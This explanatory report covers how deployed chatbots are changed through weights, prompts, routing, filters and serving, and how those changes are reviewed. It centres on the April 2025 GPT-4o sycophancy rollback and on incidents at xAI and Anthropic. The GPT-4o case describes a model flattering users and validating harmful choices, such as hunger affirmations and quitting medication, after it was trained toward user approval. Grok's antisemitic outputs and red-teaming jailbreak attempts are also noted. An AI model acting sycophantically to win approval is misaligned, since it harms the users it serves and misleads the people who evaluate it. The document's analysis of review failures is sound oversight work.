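# Risk Review of Incremental Updates to Deployed AI Models

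## How deployed AI models are changed and reviewed

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a service that a company builds around a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more of it. The company keeps changing the service after release by retraining the model, rewriting the instructions that come before every conversation, adjusting filters, or sending some conversations to a different model. Models released under new names get press coverage and long safety reports, but smaller changes are far more common. The Future Society's *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, for example, draws on 143 changelog entries from five developers. The best-known failure among such changes is a GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days because it had made the model flatter its users.

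Whether companies review these changes as carefully as a flagship release depends partly on what they count as a release. That is hard to settle because a chatbot user interacts with several components at once, and the company can change any of them.

### What a user reaches

The core of a deployed model is its weights, the billions of numbers set by training that determine how it responds to a given text. To change them, developers must train the model further and then replace the old file with the new one.

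The system prompt, a block of text that the company places before every conversation, is much easier to change because anyone with the right access can edit it without training anything. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company's apps use one to supply current information and to encourage habits such as discussing topics objectively. Anthropic's edits do not apply to the API, which developers use to connect their own software to the model, so the same Claude model can behave differently in the app and in a developer's product. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list a January 2026 system prompt update to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational.

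Developers can also change the routing rules, which automatically determine which model answers each message. Until October 2025, ChatGPT's router sent conversations with signs of acute distress to slower "reasoning" models. OpenAI then retrained GPT-5 Instant to handle distress better and sent those conversations to it instead. People in distress got answers from a different model without changing their model selection.

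Developers can also change what a deployed model answers by adjusting its safety filters, without changing its weights. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen requests for possible misuse. If a classifier flags a request, for example about cybersecurity or biology, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic deliberately made the filters too broad and planned to narrow them after launch, which would let Fable 5 answer more requests itself.

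Companies also add and remove tools, such as web search or image generation. In May 2026, OpenAI promised more readable answers from GPT-5.5 Instant and, in the same note, announced the removal of canvas, a workspace for editing text and code, from that model.

The serving software loads the weights onto the company's machines and applies settings such as how long a reasoning model may think. Engineers usually change it for speed or cost. In February 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster for developers and stated in its *Changelog* that the weights were unchanged. Other changes matter more to users. In September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded how both models understood pictures, and advised developers who use images to rerun their evaluations. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* acknowledges that changes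 to the router, the classifiers or the sampling logic (the rule for picking each next word) occasionally alter behavior even when the weights stay the same, though the company describes the differences as minor.

### How post-training changes a model

Most updates to a deployed model's weights reuse the result of the first, very large training run. The company repeats or extends post-training, the shorter stage that follows and shapes how the model answers, refuses and sounds.

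OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes post-training in two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Different signals measure whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave.

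The weighting of those signals largely determines how the resulting model behaves. Giving user approval slightly more weight can produce a noticeably different personality from the same starting point. OpenAI also tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them into one candidate. The combined model needs its own review because adjustments that test well separately may not work well together.

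### One name, several models

A snapshot is one fixed, dated version of a model. An alias is a name that the company can point at a new snapshot at any time. Developers can use a snapshot to keep behavior stable, or an alias to get the newest version without rewriting their code.

The alias "chat-latest" gives developers the model OpenAI currently runs in ChatGPT for certain users. OpenAI updated it on June 24, August 6, October 7 and November 24, 2026. A program that used the alias from early June would have had its model replaced four times by the end of November, without any change to its code. Google Cloud also offers aliases that switch automatically to each new stable Gemini model.

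"claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for a snapshot dated September 29, 2025. Anthropic stopped putting dates in its model names with the 4.6 generation, so "claude-sonnet-4-6" is itself a snapshot, even though its name has the same format as the earlier alias.

Product names do not reliably identify the underlying model. On August 6, 2026, OpenAI put a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT's chat mode and left the July version running under the same name in Codex, its coding product. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for the new version, tells the two apart by month. Anthropic, by contrast, uses two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for one underlying model. Mythos 5 has some of the safeguards lifted, and only approved organizations can use it.

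### What reviewers can look at

Before release, a company can gather several kinds of evidence about a new version, and each has its own blind spots.

Offline evaluations test a model on a prepared set of prompts. They are easy to repeat and useful for comparing versions, but they measure only what somebody thought to include. OpenAI builds some of them from real conversations that earlier models handled badly, so a score of 0.90 does not mean that 10% of the model's ordinary answers are unsafe.

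Expert testing is less formal. Experienced staff talk to the model at length and judge whether it seems right, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks". They can notice things that no test set covers, but their impressions are easy to overrule because they are not expressed as scores.

Red teaming is an attempt to make the model fail, for instance by tricking it into helping with a cyberattack. Before the release of Fable 5, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across many requests. Anthropic reported that the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Testing on that scale is expensive. In 2025 OpenAI reserved red teaming for frontier models and risky new products, which left out most updates.

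In an A/B test, some users get the new version while others keep the old one, and the company compares ratings and usage. The results are the only evidence here that comes from ordinary use. They show what people like, which may not be what is good for them. The test is also partly a release, because some users already have the new model while it is being reviewed.

Tests with simulated users and online experiments can give different results. In one of the August 2026 tests, simulated users held long conversations about self-harm with the model that were designed to be difficult. The share of the model's messages that violated policy rose from 3.3% for the version then in use to 9.9% for the new GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI saw no such increase in its online experiments. It released the model and committed to investigating the difference.

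### Capability review and behavior review

A capability review assesses what a model can do, especially whether it could help someone cause severe harm. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets capability thresholds at which stronger safeguards become mandatory. The web edition of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) describes a biology review under this framework. OpenAI gave the new GPT-5.6 Sol four tests of laboratory skill, such as finding the error in a virology protocol. The model scored above the company's indicative threshold on three, so OpenAI kept it in the "High" category and applied the same safeguards as before.

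Behavior review examines how the model tends to act, including whether it flatters users, invents facts, or responds badly to someone in crisis. It calls for different test conditions than capability review. OpenAI measures capability at the highest reasoning effort to find the upper limit, and runs its safety evaluations at the lowest because that is how most people use the model.

An update can change a model's behavior without changing the findings about its capabilities. The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol stayed in the same risk categories as the July version, but it did worse than the chat model it replaced on gore (0.765 against 0.827) and disallowed sexual content (0.914 against 0.970). OpenAI added a further filter outside the model for sexual content.

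Small updates mostly aim to change tone and helpfulness, where review has been weaker. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that it reviewed general behavior through a less robust and less formal process than the safety risks it already tracked. It had used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block launches. It promised that behavior problems could block launches from then on.

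### System cards and addenda

A system card is a company's published report on its safety tests for a model. An addendum extends the card to a later version, often relying on the earlier work. OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, describes the approach to safety as largely the same as in the previous two cards.

In 2025 OpenAI described system cards as documents for major new launches, but it has since used them more widely. Its *Deployment safety* documents include an October 29, 2026 update to the GPT-6 Luna card, although the model's name had not changed. GPT-6.1 Terra, which had a new name, received an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card. An outsider therefore cannot tell from the type of document how much a model changed. A card is also only the published part of a review, and a company may well have tested an update thoroughly without publishing anything.

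### What counts as a launch

Companies in many industries use key risk indicators, numbers that managers watch for early warning of problems. One candidate for AI companies is the review-completion indicator, the share of launches in a period whose required review was finished before release. A falling share would suggest, possibly well before any harm shows up, that people are skipping reviews or finishing them late.

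A "launch" is a change that a company's own rules say must be reviewed before users receive it, so the share of launches reviewed depends on how the company defines the term. Suppose a company makes 50 changes in a quarter. Twenty involve new weights, five of those twenty also carry a new name, and the company fully reviews only those five. It has fully reviewed 100% of its launches if a launch means a new name, but only 25% if a launch means new weights.

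There are three plausible definitions: a new model name, new weights, or any material change in behavior. They sort real changes very differently.

| Change | New name? | New weights? | Material change in behavior? |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro, June 2025 | Yes | No, same underlying model as o3 | Yes, longer thinking and answers that evaluators preferred |
| GPT-5.2 Instant personality, January 2026 | No | No, a system prompt edit | Probably, a more conversational tone |
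| Faster serving of GPT-5.2, February 2026 | No | No | None announced |
| GPT-5.5 Instant update, May 2026 | No | Presumably | Yes |
| Healthcare configurations of GPT-6 models, November 2026 | Yes | Presumably not | Yes, medical searches use a special index |

Anyone outside the company can count names, but this is the weakest of the three because the marketing department can decide the result and because it misses updates like the one to GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026. OpenAI announced that update as an improvement in style and quality, but the share of acceptable answers to the company's hardest prompts about sexual content also rose from 0.836 to 0.989. An update that can raise a safety score that much could presumably also lower one, and a count of names would not include it.

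A rule that counts changes to a model's weights would catch that update. It also suits record-keeping, since a company knows when it deploys new weights. But it misses changes a company makes through prompts, routing, filters and settings, and outsiders often cannot check whether the weights have changed. For example, OpenAI did not specify in the changelog whether its September 2026 fix for the image bug changed any weights.

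A definition based on material changes in behavior comes closest to what people care about. OpenAI's *What to expect when models change* acknowledges that even subtle differences in how a model responds may affect people's work and conversations, and after the GPT-4o episode OpenAI said that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". In that statement it promised only to try to communicate such changes, not to review them. The definition is hard to apply because somebody has to decide how large a difference is material, and a company often cannot tell whether a change has altered behavior until it has run at least some of the tests that the definition is supposed to trigger.

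Some changes in behavior are accidental. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened two of the thinking-time settings for GPT-5.2 Thinking and mistakenly shortened a third, Extended, which gives the model more time than the Standard setting. It restored Extended on February 4. For 25 days, people who chose Extended got a model with less thinking time than intended, under the same name. A definition of a launch based on behavior might well include this change, but nobody would have requested a review for a change they did not know they were making.

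## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in early 2025. OpenAI had added it to ChatGPT in May 2024 and, by May 2025, had released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness, all under the same name. Users learned little about these updates. OpenAI introduced one in August 2024 with the words "Bug fixes and performance improvements" and admitted that it could not yet tell people exactly how the answers differed.

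OpenAI started rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished on Friday. It told users that the model would choose better moments to save memories and would be better at solving science and math problems. It also mentioned subtle changes that would make the model more proactive in guiding conversations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised the new personality on X. By Saturday, he had also admitted that the model "glazes too much" (slang for flattering people) and promised a fix, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

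Staff spent the weekend watching usage and feedback, and by Sunday they knew the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they edited the system prompt to limit the damage quickly. On Monday, April 28, they began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. Free users had the earlier version by Tuesday morning, and paying users were due to get it later that day.

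The prompt edit alone would probably not have fixed the sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that system prompts affect a model's answers less than post-training does. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, said during the rollback that once training has made a model sycophantic, the behavior is in the weights and an instruction can't simply turn it off.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on April 29 and attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The software developer Simon Willison found it "relatively thin". He much preferred the longer post-mortem of May 2, which he compared to a good report on a service outage, though the fault here was in an AI's personality (Willison, 2025). Most of what outsiders know about the review comes from the second post.

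### What the model told people

Users posted screenshots within hours. One user had mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report this example in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

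DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!* gives several more examples of flattery. A user claimed to have diverted a runaway trolley to save a toaster, killing three cows and two cats, and ChatGPT answered that this was not "wrong" because the user had prioritized what mattered most to them. Another user noticed that a vase resembled one in a photograph by Josef Sudek, and ChatGPT called them "an absolute bloodhound of beauty". When someone complained about the flattery, ChatGPT praised their self-awareness.

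Other answers could have hurt someone. When a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations about hunger pangs and dizziness, ChatGPT wrote lines such as "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew". In another screenshot, the model appeared to tell a user it was "proud" of them for coming off their medication, according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*, which cited the BBC.

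These are the answers that people found striking enough to share, and some of the users were trying to provoke the model. They do not show how common such answers were, and OpenAI gave no rate in either post. OpenAI did write that, besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Willison told Fortune (2025) he worried that people might make serious life decisions based on advice meant only to make them feel good.

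### How the flattery got into the model

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them.

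OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen even if every change passes its own test. Suppose training scores each answer as

score = w × (primary signal) + (1 − w) × (user ratings),

where w is the influence of the primary signal. A candid answer gets 0.8 from the primary signal and 0.5 from users. A flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If w is 0.8, the candid answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66, so training makes candor more likely. The two answers tie when w is two thirds.

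Suppose that each of three changes lowers w by 0.06. With any one of them, w is 0.74, and with any two it is 0.68, so the candid answer still scores higher. With all three, w falls to 0.62 and the flattering answer scores higher, at about 0.71 to 0.69. An engineer who tested each change separately would have found nothing wrong.

OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and wrote that each change "may have played a part". It did not publish the actual weights. It said it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. The employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries blamed user ratings more directly. They said the teams that examined the model's training found that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

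It is not entirely clear how new the use of user ratings in training was. In the April 29 post, OpenAI described thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as an ordinary part of how it teaches its models. Three days later, it said the update had introduced an additional reward signal based on this feedback. Perhaps the company had already used the ratings in some other way and now made them a separate reward.

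Sycophancy was a known risk before the update. In 2022 Anthropic researchers found that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, does not remove sycophancy and may encourage it. A 2023 Anthropic study found that assistants trained this way gave biased feedback, repeated users' mistakes and adapted their answers to users' beliefs. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and the company had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while" before April.

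### What the review covered

The update went through OpenAI's deployment process. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers created many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes. They gave the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety to some users in A/B tests. The clear winner was a version that staff came to call "HH". Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. Then Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried it out.

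The table sets out the checks that OpenAI described in its post-mortem, with what it disclosed about each result.

| Check | What it covered | Could it block the release? | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Math, coding, chat performance, personality, general usefulness | OpenAI does not specify | Generally good, including on behavior |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users; also answers on topics such as suicide and health | Yes, at least the tests for malicious use | No failure reported |
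| Hallucination and deception tests | False statements and misleading answers | Rarely; mainly a measure of progress | None reported |
| Frontier-risk checks and red teaming | Severe harm such as bioweapons; resistance to attack | OpenAI does not specify | None reported; OpenAI reserved them for potentially frontier models, and red teaming also for risky new products |
| Expert testing | Whether the model felt helpful, respectful and true to the Model Spec | Not by itself | Some testers thought that it felt slightly off |
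| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage | Not by itself | Users liked it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not made this research part of the deployment process.

Also, the blocking tests mainly measured whether a malicious user could get the model to help hurt somebody else. A sycophantic model harms the user, who may have no bad intentions and may be enjoying the conversation. The tests on suicide and health came closer to measuring this harm, but a model can presumably handle an explicit question about suicide well and still congratulate someone on stopping their medication.

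A more basic weakness of the A/B test was that it counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of ratings the update had used as a reward in training. A model that has learned to win approval will do well on a test of approval. OpenAI made this worse by using the test to choose among several candidates. If the candidates differed in how much they flattered people, and people liked flattery, the most flattering one would tend to win. So the good A/B result added much less evidence to the good offline results than it seemed to.

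Usage figures had the same problem, because people return to assistants that flatter them as well as to useful ones. By April 2025, the share of people who returned to ChatGPT daily or weekly had become an important measure for the product team.

### What the testers noticed

OpenAI and The New York Times differ on how much the staff knew before the release. In the post-mortem, OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged as part of our internal hands-on testing", because some expert testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI added that some testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off.

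Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a much more specific warning. A member of the Model Behavior team told them that the team had found HH "off" because it praised users extravagantly and tried too hard to prolong the conversation. Three employees added that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The reporters place all this before the decision to release HH.

The two accounts may be compatible, because OpenAI's sentence is ambiguous. It could mean, as *The User Is Always… a Genius!* interprets it, that nobody asked the testers to look for sycophancy. In that case, the team could still have noticed the flattery and discussed it outside the formal test. But the sentence could also mean that the testers did not report sycophancy, which is harder to reconcile with a Slack channel on the subject. Both sides have reasons to slant their accounts. OpenAI was explaining an embarrassing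 mistake, and employees seven months later might prefer to be remembered as the ones who warned about it. Still, the Times account is more detailed and draws on several people, so it seems more likely that some staff had correctly identified the fault.

According to both accounts, OpenAI put good test numbers ahead of the misgivings of testers whose job was to judge how the model felt to use. In its post-mortem, OpenAI called this "the wrong call" and acknowledged that the testers had been noticing something its other measurements missed.

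OpenAI reviewed the update before releasing it, so an indicator that tracks only whether reviews are completed would probably have counted it as a success. The review failed because of what it measured, and because OpenAI let favorable usage data outweigh a warning that the company could not express as a score.

### Would a sycophancy test have caught it?

Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, and some AI experts told the Times that they were astounded that OpenAI had none. Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, agreed in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025) that the company should have had such tests. But he thought their absence was only part of the problem, and asked what they would have shown.

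The best evidence that a sycophancy test could have worked comes from OpenAI's next flagship release, GPT-5, in August 2025. OpenAI gave its models a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and could elicit a bad response, then scored the answers for sycophancy, with lower scores being better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052, and the slower reasoning version scored 0.040. In early A/B tests, OpenAI also measured sycophancy in a random sample of answers. It was 69% less common with the fast GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users.

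The offline test and the A/B measurement agreed in direction, so a prepared set of prompts can evidently distinguish a more sycophantic model from a less sycophantic one. OpenAI had the test running about three months after the rollback. A similar test would probably have found something unusual about a model that people on X recognized as sycophantic within a day or two.

A narrower test might have missed it, though. Some sycophancy research measures whether a model changes a correct answer when the user disagrees. The affirmations about hunger would pass that test, because the user had asked for encouragement and there was no correct answer to change. To catch a model that praises a terrible plan without getting any facts wrong, the test would have needed conversations about people's plans, moods and relationships.

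OpenAI would also have needed to decide what score was too high. If the previous version was already sycophantic, comparing the two might have shown only a moderate increase. OpenAI would then have had to act on the result, and although it had tests for hallucination and deception in April 2025, it generally did not block releases over their results. But a bad sycophancy score would at least have given the testers a number to set against the company's metrics, and they lost the argument partly because they had only an impression.

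### Which version came back

OpenAI's posts describe the restored model only as an earlier version with "more balanced" behavior. Other sources disagree about which version it was. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* identifies it as the November 20, 2024 snapshot, while Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company went back to "GG", a version released in late March 2025.

GG is the more plausible answer. OpenAI listed two updates to GPT-4o between the November and April versions, on January 29 and March 27, and described the rollback as reverting "the most recent update". Undoing only that update would restore the March version, while going back to November would have undone three. According to the Times, OpenAI chose GG to keep its improvements in math, science and coding.

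This matters because GG seems to have had a milder form of the same fault. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* quotes Altman as writing, while his staff were still working on the fix, that "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates had made the personality too sycophantic and annoying. If he meant the April update and the one before it, the earlier one was GG. eWeek also traced the trouble to the March 27 update. According to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI adjusted the system prompt of the model that stayed in service, which suggests it did not consider the older version good enough as it was.

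The sycophancy score of 0.145 probably comes from this restored model too. OpenAI's release notes list no further retraining of GPT-4o between the rollback and GPT-5, only a May 12 change to its instructions for generating images. The system card gives no score for HH, so there is no public measure of how much the rollback helped.

Some of the worst reports about ChatGPT in 2025 are consistent with a problem that lasted much longer than the April update. In March, before HH was released, Altman and other company leaders were already getting emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them in a way no human ever had. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with the chatbot. Nine of them went to the hospital and three died. The reporters do not attribute these cases to one version, and HH was in general use for only a few days. The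 rollback removed an unusually bad update, but it returned hundreds of millions of people to a model that OpenAI had also found too eager to please.

### What OpenAI promised

In the post-mortem, OpenAI promised changes to its tests, its decisions and its announcements. Outsiders can check some of them.

- It would add sycophancy evaluations to the deployment process. The GPT-5 system card shows that it had such a test by August 2025, and that it also used sycophancy scores as a reward signal when training GPT-5.
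- It would improve its offline evaluations and A/B experiments. The GPT-5 results are good evidence here as well. In April the A/B test had recorded whether people liked the model. By August OpenAI was also using A/B tests to measure how often the model was sycophantic.
- It would treat deeply personal advice as a more meaningful part of its safety work. For the October 2025 update to GPT-5 Instant, OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts and published a comparison with the August version of the same model. With GPT-5.1, OpenAI confirmed that its safety review before deployment now included tests for emotional reliance and for signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. It was still running the emotional-reliance test in May 2026, when OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant had done somewhat worse on it, though not by a statistically significant amount.
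- It would better evaluate whether models follow the Model Spec. OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since, and in October 2025 added a section that discourages language which could make users emotionally dependent on the model. But writing a rule is not the same as testing for it, and the new emotional-reliance test covers only a small part of the Spec.
- It planned, in some cases, an opt-in "alpha" phase, in which interested users would try a model before launch. The release notes through August 2026 mention no such phase. The wording committed the company to very little.
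- It would give spot checks and interactive testing more weight in final decisions. This happens inside the company, and the published safety reports, which consist largely of scores, say little about it.
- It would explicitly approve model behavior for each launch. Problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could block a release, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B test looked good.
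- It would announce updates proactively, "subtle" or not, and explain their known limitations. This belongs with its statement that there is no "small" launch.

OpenAI has kept the last promise only in part. It now announces some changes that it might once have left out, such as the January 2026 edit to the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant. In June 2025, five weeks after the post-mortem, it announced an update to ChatGPT's voice mode and, as promised, included a section on known limitations, warning of occasional drops in audio quality and unintended sounds resembling advertisements or background music.

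OpenAI has been less candid in its later notes on the main chat models. Between October 2025 and May 2026, it announced updates to GPT-5 Instant, GPT-5.2 Instant, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant. The notes describe improvements in tone, style or support for people in distress, and none lists a known limitation of the updated model. The May 2026 note on GPT-5.5 Instant gives little more information about the model's behavior than the note of April 25, 2025 did. OpenAI also listed some changes late. The entry for the January 10, 2026 cuts in thinking time is dated February 4.

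The safety reports partly make up for this, since OpenAI now also publishes them for some updates that keep a model's name, such as the October 2026 update to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A user who reads only the release notes would get a more favorable impression than one who also finds the safety reports.

The promise to block launches over behavior is the most important one because it concerns the decision that went wrong in April. It is also among the hardest to check, because an update that OpenAI stopped just before launch would not appear in its release notes.

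On June 6, 2025, OpenAI made a second rollback, withdrawing a new snapshot of o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, less than a week after deploying it. The update was meant to improve the length of the model's responses, but automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags. Public complaints had played a large part in spotting the problem in April. This time OpenAI credited its own software, but the faulty version had again already reached users.

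Commercial pressure has also continued. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" to all employees. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he wrote that the company was facing its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. This means that a team objecting to a popular update would still be arguing against the kind of figure that had helped HH win, though it does not show that OpenAI broke its promise.

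## Finding silent changes to prompts, routing and serving

A company that starts its risk reviews from a list of new models will overlook changes to prompts, routing and servers, such as OpenAI's emergency edit to GPT-4o's system prompt. Users often hear about these changes only after something goes wrong.

### Two changes to Grok's instructions

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to posts on his social network, X. On May 14, 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone changed the reply bot's prompt so that it gave a set answer on a political topic. For a few hours, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics.

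xAI reversed the change and called it unauthorized. It gave no figure for how many people had seen such replies. The company did have a review process for prompt changes, but somebody had "circumvented" it, according to the statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI promised additional checks on employees' ability to edit the prompt. This was not the first such case. Igor Babuschkin of xAI had earlier put another prompt change down to an employee who made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation".

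A second incident, in which Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", began at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, 2025, and lasted 16 hours. xAI noticed the problem on the morning of July 8 and disabled the bot that afternoon. Its engineers then tested parts of the instructions separately to find the lines responsible. These included a statement that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and an instruction to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, which could lead it to mirror antisemitic posts.

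In a statement quoted at length in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI blamed an update to other code that fed into the bot. The update brought back instructions xAI had stopped using, so nobody seems to have written them for that release. A review triggered by prompt edits would not have started. xAI did not say whether anyone had reviewed the code update. It deleted the old instructions, reran the posts and threads that had triggered the behavior, and added monitoring and pre-release checks. This suggests its earlier checks were not designed for a prompt change that arrives through other software.

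By then xAI was publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It copied them there by hand, and the public copy misled outsiders because it did not match what Grok was receiving. In *14 posts tagged “grok”*, Willison first suspected a published line about politically incorrect claims. xAI then blamed different lines, which appeared nowhere in the published history.

Willison also quotes Ian Bicking, who doubted that a prompt edit could explain so much, because a similar edit would not turn other companies' models into Nazis. If Bicking is right, reviewers can't judge a prompt just by reading it and have to test it with the model that will receive it.

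### A different model in mid-conversation

In September 2025, some ChatGPT users found that the model they had selected was not always the one answering. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* dates the discovery to September 27, when data from the app showed ChatGPT sending prompts to an undocumented model called "gpt-5-chat-safety". The next day, OpenAI's Nick Turley confirmed that the company had started testing a "safety routing system". He said the system could switch models for a single message when a conversation touched on sensitive and emotional topics, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

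OpenAI had described such routing in a blog post on September 2, but only for "acute distress". The Decoder pointed out that Turley's description covered many more conversations. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that users couldn't turn the routing off or easily tell when it happened. Turley did not say when the routing began or what share of messages it affected.

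OpenAI kept the router and gave itself 120 days to improve it, according to *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT*. On October 3 it deployed the retrained GPT-5 Instant that took over the conversations about distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the updated model gave 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the desired behavior. The addendum came out on October 27, more than three weeks after users got the new model.

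Turley mentioned no review of the router, though OpenAI may have done one internally. A normal model review would have been poorly suited to the router anyway, because two models can each pass every safety test while the router between them misclassifies ordinary sadness as a crisis. The second model also has to continue a conversation already under way, which a test on fresh prompts would not measure.

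### Faults in the servers behind Claude

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. In August and September 2025, three overlapping faults made Claude's answers worse, although Anthropic had not meant to change any of the models.

The first began on August 5, when some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could take in much longer texts. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29 Anthropic changed its load balancing, the way it spreads requests across servers, and many more requests went to the wrong servers. The share was 16% in the worst hour of August 31. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Some were affected repeatedly because the system tended to keep sending a user's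 follow-up messages to the same server. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4 and finished rolling it out on its own platform by September 16 and on Amazon's Bedrock service by September 18.

InfoQ (2025) summarizes the other two faults. In the second, misconfigured TPU servers corrupted answers from Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 on August 25–28 and from Sonnet 4 until September 2. The third, a hidden bug in a compiler (the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip), affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), later listed Opus 3 as also affected by the compiler bug.

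A pre-release review was unlikely to catch these faults, because it is presumably run on servers that are working properly, and nobody repeats it when an engineer adjusts the load balancing. User complaints were also hard to interpret, since each fault had different symptoms on different platforms.

### Claude Code and DeepSeek in 2026

Claude Code users again got worse results in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three changes in the software around the model. The weights stayed the same, and developers using Claude through the API were unaffected.

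| Change | In effect (2026) | Models | What Anthropic had checked | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Internal tests showed slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits | Users preferred better answers to faster ones |
| Old reasoning deleted when a session had been idle for over an hour | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, use by staff | A bug deleted the reasoning on every later turn, so Claude forgot why it was doing things |
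| Prompt line limiting the length of answers | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Several weeks of internal testing with no regressions | A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop for Opus 4.6 and 4.7 |

Anthropic's engineers had followed a review process each time, unlike the employee who edited Grok's prompt in May. A message in the product explained the first change, so it was not silent. The reviews failed because two unrelated experiments hid the deletion bug from staff who tried to reproduce it, and because the evaluations for the prompt line were too narrow.

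InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that symptoms depended on when people used Claude Code and which features they relied on. Anthropic reset all subscribers' usage limits. It also promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to have more staff use the same version as the public.

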